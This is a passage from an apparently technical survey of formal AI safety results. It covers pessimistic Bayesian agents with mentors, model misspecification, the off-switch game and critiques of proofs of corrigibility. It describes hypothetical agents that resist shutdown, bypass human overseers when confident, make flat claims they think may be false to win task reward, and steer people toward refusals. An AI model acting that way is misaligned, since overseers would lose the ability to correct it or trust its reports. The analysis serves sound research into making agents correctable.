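That list was short and designed to contain the truth. Suppose instead that the true hypothesis is a computer program 1,000 bits long, and that a program's prior probability halves with each extra bit. Then $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-302}$, and the agent has to take seriously almost any disaster that fits the data and takes fewer bits to describe.

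The hypotheses "harm occurs" and "somebody records harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so the method keeps both when $\alpha$ is small. A useful side effect is that the agent can avoid even the first instance of tampering with the records, if the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent around a similar idea. The agent selects hypotheses about the world in order of weight, heaviest first, until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total weight. It then follows the plan with the best expected reward in the worst of those worlds. An agent this pessimistic would explore very little, so it can hand over control to a mentor, either a person or a program people already trust. It does so when it estimates, using a random draw from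 its beliefs, that the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, or when every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

They proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking falls towards 0. The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not happened before. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except when the mentor is choosing, is at least

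$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world $\mu$.

The proof uses a modified copy of the true world, where all rewards drop to 0 forever once $E$ happens. Until then, the two worlds predict the same observations, so no data can distinguish them, and the copy always has $c_E$ times the weight of the original. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the worlds the agent considers. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses a different plan or asks the mentor.

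This makes the problem easier, because people only have to trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe, without having to define one or even recognise one. It is much easier to find a driver who stays on the road than to list every way of leaving it. But the theorem assumes that the true world is among the hypotheses, that actual rewards stay above some fixed positive number, and that a program could detect $E$ within set limits on time or memory. The required $\beta$ can also be very high. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are each one in a thousand, 99% confidence requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true hypothesis gains weight before the agent takes over.

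### A warm year

Now suppose that the robot's brakes fail on every freezing day and on no other day, and that the year of data included no freezing days. The agent with two hypotheses puts the risk at no more than 2% on any day. In the first cold spell, the brakes fail every day. Each failure doubles the weight of the 2% hypothesis relative to the 1% hypothesis, so after ten failures in a row the agent is 96% sure that the brakes fail on 2% of days, and its bound on the risk is still 2%.

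The bound fails even though every step of the updating was correct, because the truth was not on the list of hypotheses and more data cannot add it. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general theory. The influence of a badly chosen prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of leaving out the truth generally does not. Under standard conditions, the weight concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth on average over all the data. That hypothesis can still be badly wrong about the few days that matter.

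Larger sets of hypotheses can lead to worse failures. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a result by Grünwald and Langford in which most of the weight stays on bad hypotheses forever, though it keeps moving from one bad hypothesis to another. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) cites a proof that, for some sets of hypotheses, every Bayesian predictor falls further behind the best hypothesis at a steady rate, while some non-Bayesian predictor does not.

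With the right hypothesis on the list, the method works well, even against a danger the agent has never seen. For example, "fails whenever it freezes" might start with a prior weight of only 0.001, with the rest shared equally between the other two hypotheses. It predicted the year without failures perfectly, so it ends the year with 7% of the weight. When frost is forecast, a cautious agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ sets the bound at 100% and keeps the robot indoors. But "fails from day 366 onwards" predicted that year just as well. If it is on the list too, the agent also keeps the robot indoors on day 366, for no good reason.

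### Putting everything on the list

Cohen and Hutter avoid omissions by including every world that a computer program could simulate, including worlds with chance events. They argue that this makes realizability an innocuous assumption, and it is hard to fault as a claim about the physical world. However, nobody can compute the weights on all these worlds. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a list short enough to compute with is unlikely to contain an exact description of the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

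Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, show how far the long list can go. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it considers a reward of $-L$ possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. When the value it expects drops to $-1$ or below, a mentor takes over. They proved that the agent does about as well as its best mentor or better, except on a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the total number. If the shortest program that recognises an event is $K$ bits long, and

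$$L \ge 2^{K+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does.

The proof of this safety result relies only on the prior, which always leaves enough weight on worlds where everything goes wrong at the first occurrence of such an event. Realizability is needed only for the results on performance and on how seldom the agent needs help. This is a considerable improvement on the 2020 theorem, but the numbers involved are very large. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, $L$ must exceed $10^{30}$. If the true world takes 1,000 bits and the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, the proved limit on how often it hands over for safety is about $10^{35}$ steps. The agent might need far less help, but the theorem allows it to ask for help at every step of any realistic lifetime.

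Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute their agent exactly, that it avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs. They hope neural networks can approximate the agent, citing evidence that large networks favour simple explanations in a similar way.

### When the world contains other learners

Realizability is particularly hard to satisfy when several agents learn about one another. Suppose two players each assume that the other repeats a fixed pattern of at most ten moves. A player who watches for such patterns and exploits them is no longer repeating one, so once both players do this, both assumptions are false. Enlarging the set of strategies doesn't obviously help, because the best way to learn about the larger set may also lie outside it. In 1993, the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer asked for a reasonably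 large set that contains the best responses to its own strategies. Finding such a set is called the *grain of truth problem*, and many early results on it were impossibility proofs.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solved a version of the problem with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves query the device. Such a device would normally lead to paradox, because a program could query it about whether the program will output 1 or 0, then output the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in such cases. If it answers "1" half the time, the program also outputs 1 half the time, so the probabilities match.

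*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes the argument, noting that the earlier version had not fully stated or proved a solution to the original problem. Its set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to the set. But all players must rely on the same oracle, which is only *limit-computable*. A program can approximate it ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. The players' strategies also converge only to an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone, though the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

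Kosoy and Pathak (2026) still describe the problem as open in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. They want a "general and natural" set of strategies, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a solution. An oracle that no program can exactly compute settles a question in game theory but is of limited use to somebody building an agent.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

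*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and others developed, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, rather than a single distribution that gives a probability for everything. The agent judges each action by how well it does under the worst distribution in the set. For example, a hypothesis could be "The brakes fail on at most 2% of days above freezing." This is true of the robot, but it doesn't cover freezing days. An agent that relied on it would assume the worst about the brakes on those days and stay indoors.

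The assumption is now weaker because some hypothesis has to include the truth but need not match it exactly. This resembles the nondeterministic models of guaranteed safe AI, except that the agent learns which set is right. Somebody still has to make sure the hypotheses leave the right things open. If all of them limit failures to 2% "on every day", frost breaks the guarantee as before.

The guarantee also becomes weaker. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied the simplest case, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action, sees the outcome and collects a reward. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, the learner competes with the value

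$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward of } x]$$

which is the best reward per round that somebody who knew $h^*$ could be sure of. The *regret* is the amount by which the learner's total reward falls short of $V^*$ times the number of rounds. If $h^*$ allows anything to happen, even the worst strategy meets this standard, and the guarantee is vacuous.

Kosoy proved that regret over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ for a broad class of such problems, so the average regret per round shrinks towards 0. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) reduced one factor in the bound from the square of the hypothesis space's dimension to the dimension itself. With 100 dimensions, that makes the bound 100 times smaller.

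Neither result limited the computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that can be solved in polynomial time with regret still close to $\sqrt{T}$, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved their first bound of $T^{2/3}$. In this case, the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball, and the reward and constraints are linear. Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), make the problem NP-hard. Unless P = NP, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis would then have no fast general method for finding the best action.

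Aryal and colleagues built the first small infra-Bayesian agent of this general type. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in an environment with unknown probabilities. It handles only problems in which its actions do not change the situation it faces next.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A regret bound of $\sqrt{T}$ allows a total loss of 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. That may be acceptable for advertisements, but if a loss of 1 means that a robot has killed somebody, the bound does not guarantee safety, because it allows 1,000 deaths.

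*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore sets a stricter goal, which multiplies the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and requires its shortfall against a mentor over the whole run to shrink towards 0. The agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in the rest. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. Plaut shows that this cannot always work, because if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be better than doing nothing.

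Both approaches can do without a complete description of the world, but they need a measure of distance that reflects danger. The robot's brakes work at one degree above freezing and fail at one degree below, even though the two temperatures are very close.

### Safe according to whom?

A newer proposal changes the conclusion instead. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to train an AI that only estimates probabilities, and never to reward it for the effects of its answers. They state realizability as a requirement for accuracy, arguing that language, mathematics and code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. Their safety theorem does not rely on it. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would lead to serious harm even behind a guardrail:

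$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues have not measured either number, but they argue that both should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training never rewards.

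The theorem measures the risk of harm by the ideal Bayesian beliefs given the data, not by the truth. With only the two original hypotheses about the brakes, a predictor that matched those beliefs perfectly would put the risk on a freezing day at about 1%. It would be honest in the paper's sense even though the brakes would fail. The theorems do not settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the hazards, which the paper treats as a separate question.

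## Why does the robot in the off-switch game defer, and when does it stop?

The agents in the last section had to learn facts about the world, such as whether brakes fail in frost. An agent that serves people also has to learn what they want. A well-known theorem shows that an agent that is unsure what people want can have a good reason to let them switch it off.

Agents with a fixed goal usually have a reason to resist being switched off. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has to stop people from switching it off on the way, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers use *corrigibility* to mean accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge.

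Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot with a different goal, namely to do what is best for a particular person by her own standards. The robot is considering one action, which is worth $U$ to her. She knows $U$, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which bypasses her and yields $U$.
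- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either allows the action, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. On average this is at least as good as the better of the other two options:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

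Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, because $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better, so it does not disable the off switch even when it is almost sure the action is good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress the premises that the person chooses well and that the robot is unsure what she wants. They also assume that the robot's goal is to do what is best for her. Giving an AI that goal is a large part of what safety researchers are trying to achieve.

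### How often may the person be wrong?

Let the action be worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. If $p = 0.6$, acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and waiting for a person who never errs is worth 6. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10p - 10e$$

and acting is worth $20p - 10$. For $p$ above one half, the robot therefore waits only if $e$ is below $1-p$. At $p = 0.95$, acting is worth 9. Waiting is worth 9.1 if she errs 4% of the time, but only 8.9 if she errs 6% of the time, so in that case the robot acts without asking.

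The robot estimates that acting would be a mistake with probability $1-p$. It defers only while it thinks the person errs less often than that, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its estimate is accurate. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and switching off 0. The robot puts $p$ at 0.95, but such actions are really good only 70% of the time, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates an average of 9 for acting and 8.5 for waiting, so it acts. In fact, acting yields 4 on average and waiting yields 6. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in the robot's beliefs about itself and the person.

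The threshold changes when the stakes are unequal. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, a robot with $p = 0.95$ defers to any human who errs less than about 34% of the time. This is encouraging for dangerous actions, as long as the robot recognises the danger.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should defer to everyone. They say it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch in a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. For adults, they assume that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, a person decides wrongly 38% of the time about an action worth 1, but only 0.7% of the time about an action worth 10. That assumption seems fair for hotel bookings, but less plausible for plans so large and complicated that hardly anyone can judge them.

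*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption and allows any pattern of human error and any beliefs about $U$. Its proof shows that waiting beats acting exactly when the losses the person prevents by stopping bad actions outweigh, on average, the gains she forgoes by stopping good ones. (The printed corollary omits a term, and so implies that the robot never prefers to act.) The robot therefore defers to some people and not others, and it can bypass someone who catches more bad actions than a person it defers to. With $p = 0.95$ and stakes of 10 again, a person who stops every bad action but also 6% of the good ones prevents an average loss of 0.5 and forgoes an average gain of 0.57, so the robot bypasses her. It would wait for someone who never stops a good action but lets half of the bad ones through.

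### A mistake in the robot's goal

The robot has so far understood what it should maximise and lacked only some information. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered what happens if the programmers make a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning them from her behaviour.)

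In Carey's example, a safe plan is worth 1. A risky plan is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. In one case out of ten, a sign error in the code makes the robot value the risky plan at 2 or 54 instead. This faulty robot is uncertain about the person's preferences, as the theorem requires, but it values the risky plan above the safe one in every possibility it considers. It therefore ignores any instruction to stop. In 5% of all cases this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases add at most 1.9, and the average is negative whatever the person does.

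The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about her preferences are correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem as a sign error. Either mistake stops the robot from deferring, and these are the kinds of mistake that people want an off switch for.

Carey then considered a robot whose programmers had hard-wired it to obey the shutdown instruction. This raises the average to 0.9, because the person can now stop the faulty robot before it does harm. But if the robot can avoid situations where the button works, the problem returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even a robot with no fault shut down. Compensating the robot for exactly what it loses by shutting down removes most of its reason to resist, but a trivial gain, such as reusing the button's parts, is enough to make it resist again.

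Carey's preferred solution is a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when there are serious errors elsewhere. The safety argument would then assume that the module is correct and that the rest of the system has no incentive to get around it, instead of assuming that the prior and the reward function contain no errors. The record of seL4 suggests that people can prove a small module correct. Proving the claim about incentives is much harder, because it concerns the whole system.

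### Learning enough to stop asking

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about $U$ only by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this warning into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from MIRI, the AI safety organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, to Russell's group at Berkeley.

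Suppose a robot looks after a garden and thinks the owners are equally likely to want vegetables or flowers. Planting half of each is worth 4 to them either way. If the robot switches off, the owners, who know what they want, do the work themselves and get 7. If these are the only options, the robot should accept shutdown. But if it could keep running, watch what they buy at the garden centre, and then plant the right thing more skilfully than they could, they would get 10. This gives the robot a reason to avoid the switch, and it has that reason from the start if it can foresee how much it will learn.

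Keeping the robot ignorant doesn't solve this. It defers only because it believes that its owners' choices reflect what they want, and that belief lets it learn from watching them. Watching may still leave some doubt, as with the customer who always buys tea. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot with a simple model of people can remain unsure of a person's true goal after seeing an action that suits two goals, even if the person acts perfectly. But if no possible observation could remove the doubt, the robot will average over the possible goals and pursue the average.

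If the owners want vegetables or flowers, they lose nothing by the robot's refusal, since they get 10 instead of 7. But if they want to keep their lawn, a robot that never considered that possibility will study the owners carefully, conclude that they want vegetables or flowers, and dig up the grass. When they object, it has no hypothesis under which stopping is right. This is the same failure of realizability as in the last section, but it involves preferences instead of brakes.

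Defenders of the approach conclude that the wrong prior causes the problem and that learning itself does no harm. They add that a robot may be useful for a long time before it has learned all it can. Both points seem right, but they don't answer the critics' main complaint. The critics wanted corrigibility as a safeguard in case nobody can write down a prior that leads to people's true values. As Arbital argues, anyone who had such a prior could let the AI learn and act on the result. The robot in this case defers only until it has learned enough, or expects to.

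### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the others, including that the person is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goal.

In one of their examples, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows only whether the code it has obtained is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

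| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. Over all four cases, this averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So in the best joint strategy, the assistant acts without asking the person half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

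If the assistant could tell her the type of code, she could make the right decision in every case. Always waiting would then be worth 2, and the assistant would always defer. Garber and colleagues proved this in general for an AI that can communicate everything it has observed. But letting the AI communicate only somewhat more, or giving the person only some of the missing information, can make the AI defer less. They constructed games in which one extra message takes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting. In another version of the file example, the person sees the full version number instead of just its first digit, and the assistant starts running one type of code without asking.

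This shifts the difficulty to communication. An AI can easily report two types of code, but one that has read a million documents can't pass on all of them, and the person couldn't absorb them if it did.

### Listening without obeying

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage to the game in which the person first tells the robot some of her preferences, such as how much butter she likes in a risotto. The robot uses these to estimate her tastes, then chooses whether to act, do nothing or defer. Deferring is always optimal if she never makes mistakes and the robot is still uncertain about her tastes. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain, and may not defer even then.

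Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 games in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. The robot never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of the person's tastes. This supports advising designers to avoid models that don't represent their own uncertainty. But the theorem assumes that the person and the robot start from the same correct prior. Benavoli and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in real use, so Carey's objection applies here too.

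Deference also depends on how much asking reduces the payoff. At $p = 0.95$ in the ±10 game, waiting for a person who never errs is worth only 0.5 more than acting, so the robot stops asking if a question reduces the payoff by more than that. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relaxed the assumptions that asking carries no penalty, that the game has a single round, and that the person is rational. A small change to any of these could end deference, although the robot might still come close to deferring and so avoid the worst outcomes.

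Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questioned whether the robot will really learn what the person wants. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. He believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking an unerring Alice is worth 40.5. If there is a chance $\epsilon$ that her answer misleads him, because he mishears it or she deceives herself, asking is worth

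$$40.5 - 41\epsilon$$

Rob therefore books without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. He thinks he has a 10% chance of being wrong, so in the simpler game he would still have asked Alice at error rates up to almost 10%. But here, on average, she loses only 5 from an unwanted booking and 45 from a wrong refusal. If Rob has underestimated how much she would hate the hotel, he has also underestimated the value of asking.

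Learning from people is different from obeying them. At $\epsilon = 2\%$, Rob would be willing to listen to Alice as long as he could still decide afterwards, and he would then book whatever she said. Neth calls this "cold comfort".

Neth also doubts that real agents will always want to learn. An agent whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also often too slow to compute, so a realistic agent can't be certain that it will update correctly, and any doubt about this can make refusing free information rational in some situations. These worries matter when answers can mislead or when the robot makes the final choice. They don't affect a robot that only carries out an unerring person's decision, because waiting is then at least as good as acting, whatever $U$ turns out to be.

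### How defenders read these results

Many defenders accept all of these counterexamples. They see the theorem as an explanation of why deference can be in a robot's interest, and the premises as advice to designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves drew the lesson that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, while one that is too uncertain is of little use. Designers should therefore make the robot's uncertainty match the evidence. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that agents with settled goals gain from weakening human control, but still grants that an uncertain agent prefers to defer under the theorem's conditions.

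A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* writes that "where there's a proof there's also an assumption", but adds that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. Defenders can also ask why anyone should mind if a robot bypasses a person for her own benefit, since in the file-deletion game that is by definition the best outcome for her. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what people care about, so maximising them could be harmful.

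Much of this dispute depends on what the switch is for. If it is meant to correct occasional mistakes by a robot with a sound goal and accurate beliefs, the theorem gives a good reason to expect cooperation. The robot may overrule a person at times, but on average it will be right to. If the switch is a last resort for when the goal or the beliefs are wrong, the theorem gives little reason to expect cooperation, because it assumes that both are right. Designers can sometimes measure how accurate the beliefs are. An assistant that books hotels can predict a thousand of Alice's answers before it books anything alone, and its designers can count how often it is right. They can't do this for a plan that would permanently change the climate, because they can't try such a plan repeatedly.

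More recently, researchers have tried to build the premises into the system. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the game to many rounds. In each round, the AI chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. They proved that, under certain conditions on the incentives, the human never loses when the AI gains by acting alone more often in a given situation. They treat these conditions as specifications that a designer can meet by setting the costs of asking and overseeing and the penalties for safety violations. In their main test, two language models played the AI and the human on tasks such as managing smart locks, and learned to reduce violations. This is better than hoping the premises hold by chance, but the designer still has to define a violation in order to penalise it.

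## What does a recent proof of corrigibility put into its premises?

The robots in the off-switch game defer because deferring serves their goal, so they stop deferring once they are confident enough in their own judgment or have too little confidence in the person's. A designer could instead reward deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this and presents its result as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. It also proves that an ordinary single reward cannot achieve corrigibility and that no program can check every possible agent for it.

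Nate Soares and three colleagues set the standard for corrigibility in 2015 with five requirements. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button, doesn't try to get the button pressed, passes these properties on to any agent it creates, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

### Five utilities and their weights

Nayebi's assistant sees part of the situation, sends the person a message and makes one of three moves. It can act at once (which bypasses the switch), wait for permission, or switch itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five scores, called utilities:

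$$U = \alpha_1U_1 + \alpha_2U_2 + \alpha_3U_3 + \alpha_4U_4 + \alpha_5U_5$$

The weights descend from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. The last column of the table gives an example that the rest of the argument can use.

| Utility | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 8 |
| $U_2$, switch access | 0, minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works | 5 |
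| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if everything the assistant told the person is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| $U_4$, low impact | 0, minus the average change in a list of other quantities the designers chose | 3 |
| $U_5$, task | The value of the outcome, between $-B$ and $B$ | 1 |

The weights must also be far enough apart:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c|}\alpha_5$$

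Here $c$ is the mildest nonzero penalty for impact. With $B = 1$ and $c = -1$, the example weights pass, since 8 > 6.5, 4 > 2.5 and 3 > 2.

Theorem 1 states that under these conditions every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch alone, tells only truths, has no measured impact, and pursues the task as far as all this allows. The proof that it waits compares two cases. An assistant that waits but does everything else as badly as possible scores 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, while one that acts without permission but does everything else perfectly scores −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. Waiting therefore scores higher whatever else happens. In general, the difference is at least $2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$, and the first weight condition is just the requirement that this number be positive.

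The designers give the assistant a large reward for waiting, and the theorem's conclusion is that it waits. This is close to assuming the conclusion, but it removes some premises. In the original game, the robot stopped deferring if the person erred too often, if its own prior was wrong, or if the two couldn't share what they knew. Nayebi points out that none of these conditions matter here, because the reward for waiting doesn't depend on what the person knows or how well she chooses. The assistant would wait even if the task utility had a sign error, like the one in Carey's example.

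The theorem now assumes that the three moves are easy to tell apart. A chatbot acts on the world mainly by sending messages, and in this model it may send one before anyone has approved anything. To score deference in a real system, someone has to decide which outputs count as "acting", and that decision is much of what makes an AI hard to oversee.

### Which steps do real work?

The proof that the assistant leaves the switch alone consists of the remark that waiting never disables it. This is true of the waiting itself, but after the assistant waits, the person can approve an action that happens to break the switch.

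The truthfulness step has a gap. The truthfulness utility compares each statement with the true state of the world, which neither the assistant nor the person can see under Nayebi's definitions. The proof takes an assistant that sometimes says false things and replaces each false statement with a true one or with silence, changing nothing else. But the assistant can't make that replacement, because it doesn't know which of its statements are false.

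Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a hotel is quiet, and Alice will book only if it says flatly that it is. A quiet room is worth 1 to her, a noisy one −1, and no booking 0. If the assistant says "it's quiet", it expects 3.6 for truthfulness (a weight of 4 times 0.9) and 0.9 for the task, for a total of 4.5. If it says nothing, or says only what it has read about the hotel, it gets 4 for truthfulness and 0 for the task. The best assistant therefore makes the flat claim and is wrong one time in twenty, although by Theorem 1 all its messages should be true. With these weights, it makes the claim whenever it is more than 90% sure.

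This is reasonable behaviour, and most people would call it honest. But a larger weight on truthfulness only raises the threshold. With an infinite weight, the assistant would never say anything that had any chance of being false. Designers could instead compare its statements with its own beliefs, but they would again have to find out what a black-box system believes.

The low-impact step assumes that the assistant can always find a true message that leads to no measured impact. If the designers' list includes Alice's bank balance, a booking changes the balance and incurs the penalty of 3, which is more than the task could ever make up for, while a refusal changes nothing. The assistant must wait and mustn't lie, but it still chooses which truths to tell, so it does best by mentioning the building site next door to encourage a refusal. In Nayebi's game a refusal means pressing the off switch,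 so this assistant is trying to get itself switched off, which the third of the five requirements forbids.

A shorter list avoids the problem. The latest version defines two items in detail: whether somebody can still switch the assistant off, and whether its five utilities and their weights are unchanged. Booking a hotel affects neither item, but flooding the kitchen doesn't either, so a list this short protects little besides the switch. The theorem holds for any list that always leaves a zero-impact message available, and choosing one that also covers the harms people care about is the old problem of specifying harm.

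### Does waiting make the outcome good?

An assistant can satisfy the requirements for corrigibility and still do damage. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth, gets approval and takes the harmful action. An assistant can also be beneficial without being corrigible, for example if it bypasses the switch to do something useful.

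To get from corrigibility to benefit, Nayebi borrows three conditions that Carey and Tom Everitt published in 2023. *Obedience* means that the system shuts down when the person tells it to. *Vigilance* means that she tells it to shut down whenever, given everything she has observed, she should expect the action to turn out worse than switching off. *Caution* means that switching off is worth at least 0 on average, so that shutdown is not itself a harm. If all three hold, the average outcome is at least 0.

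Theorem 1 covers the assistant's part of this. The reward for waiting had removed the need to assume a competent human, but the vigilance assumption restores it. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi likewise said that the assistant's best policy does not depend on the person but that the benefit requires a vigilant overseer. The paper calls the assumption mild, and it is for a hotel booking, which Alice can judge in a minute. But an overseer who has to approve ten thousand lines of code an hour will probably stop being vigilant within a few hours, and vigilance as defined allows no lapses. Vigilance is also relative to what Alice knows, so she can approve a dangerous action and still count as vigilant if nobody has told her about the danger.

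### Many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the result to an assistant that acts over multiple steps, may create other agents, and has learned its utilities imperfectly. The theorem's conditions are the same in the paper's first version, from July 2025, and its newest, which the workshop published in February 2026.

Breaking a rule now can pay off later, so the reward for good behaviour in the current round has to outweigh anything the assistant could gain afterwards. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the weight that the assistant gives to the next round relative to this one. No round's score can exceed

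$$B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

in either direction, so one change of behaviour can alter the score of each later round by at most $2B_{\max}$. Discounted and added up, that comes to $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Theorem 3 requires three margins to exceed this amount. They are the least that the assistant gains in one round by waiting, by telling the truth, and by avoiding impact.

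The margin for avoiding impact is $|c|\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$, which is less than $\alpha_4$. Since $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of the four safety weights, $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$. The condition therefore implies

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}$$

Taking all the margins together lowers the limit on $\gamma$ further. If $E$ is the amount each margin must exceed, then $\alpha_4$, $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_2$ are each above $E$, and the margin for waiting requires $\alpha_1$ to be above $2E$. So $B_{\max}$ is more than $5E$, which gives $\gamma < 1/11$. Such an assistant gives a reward two rounds away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. Designers who train agents for long tasks often set $\gamma$ around 0.99.

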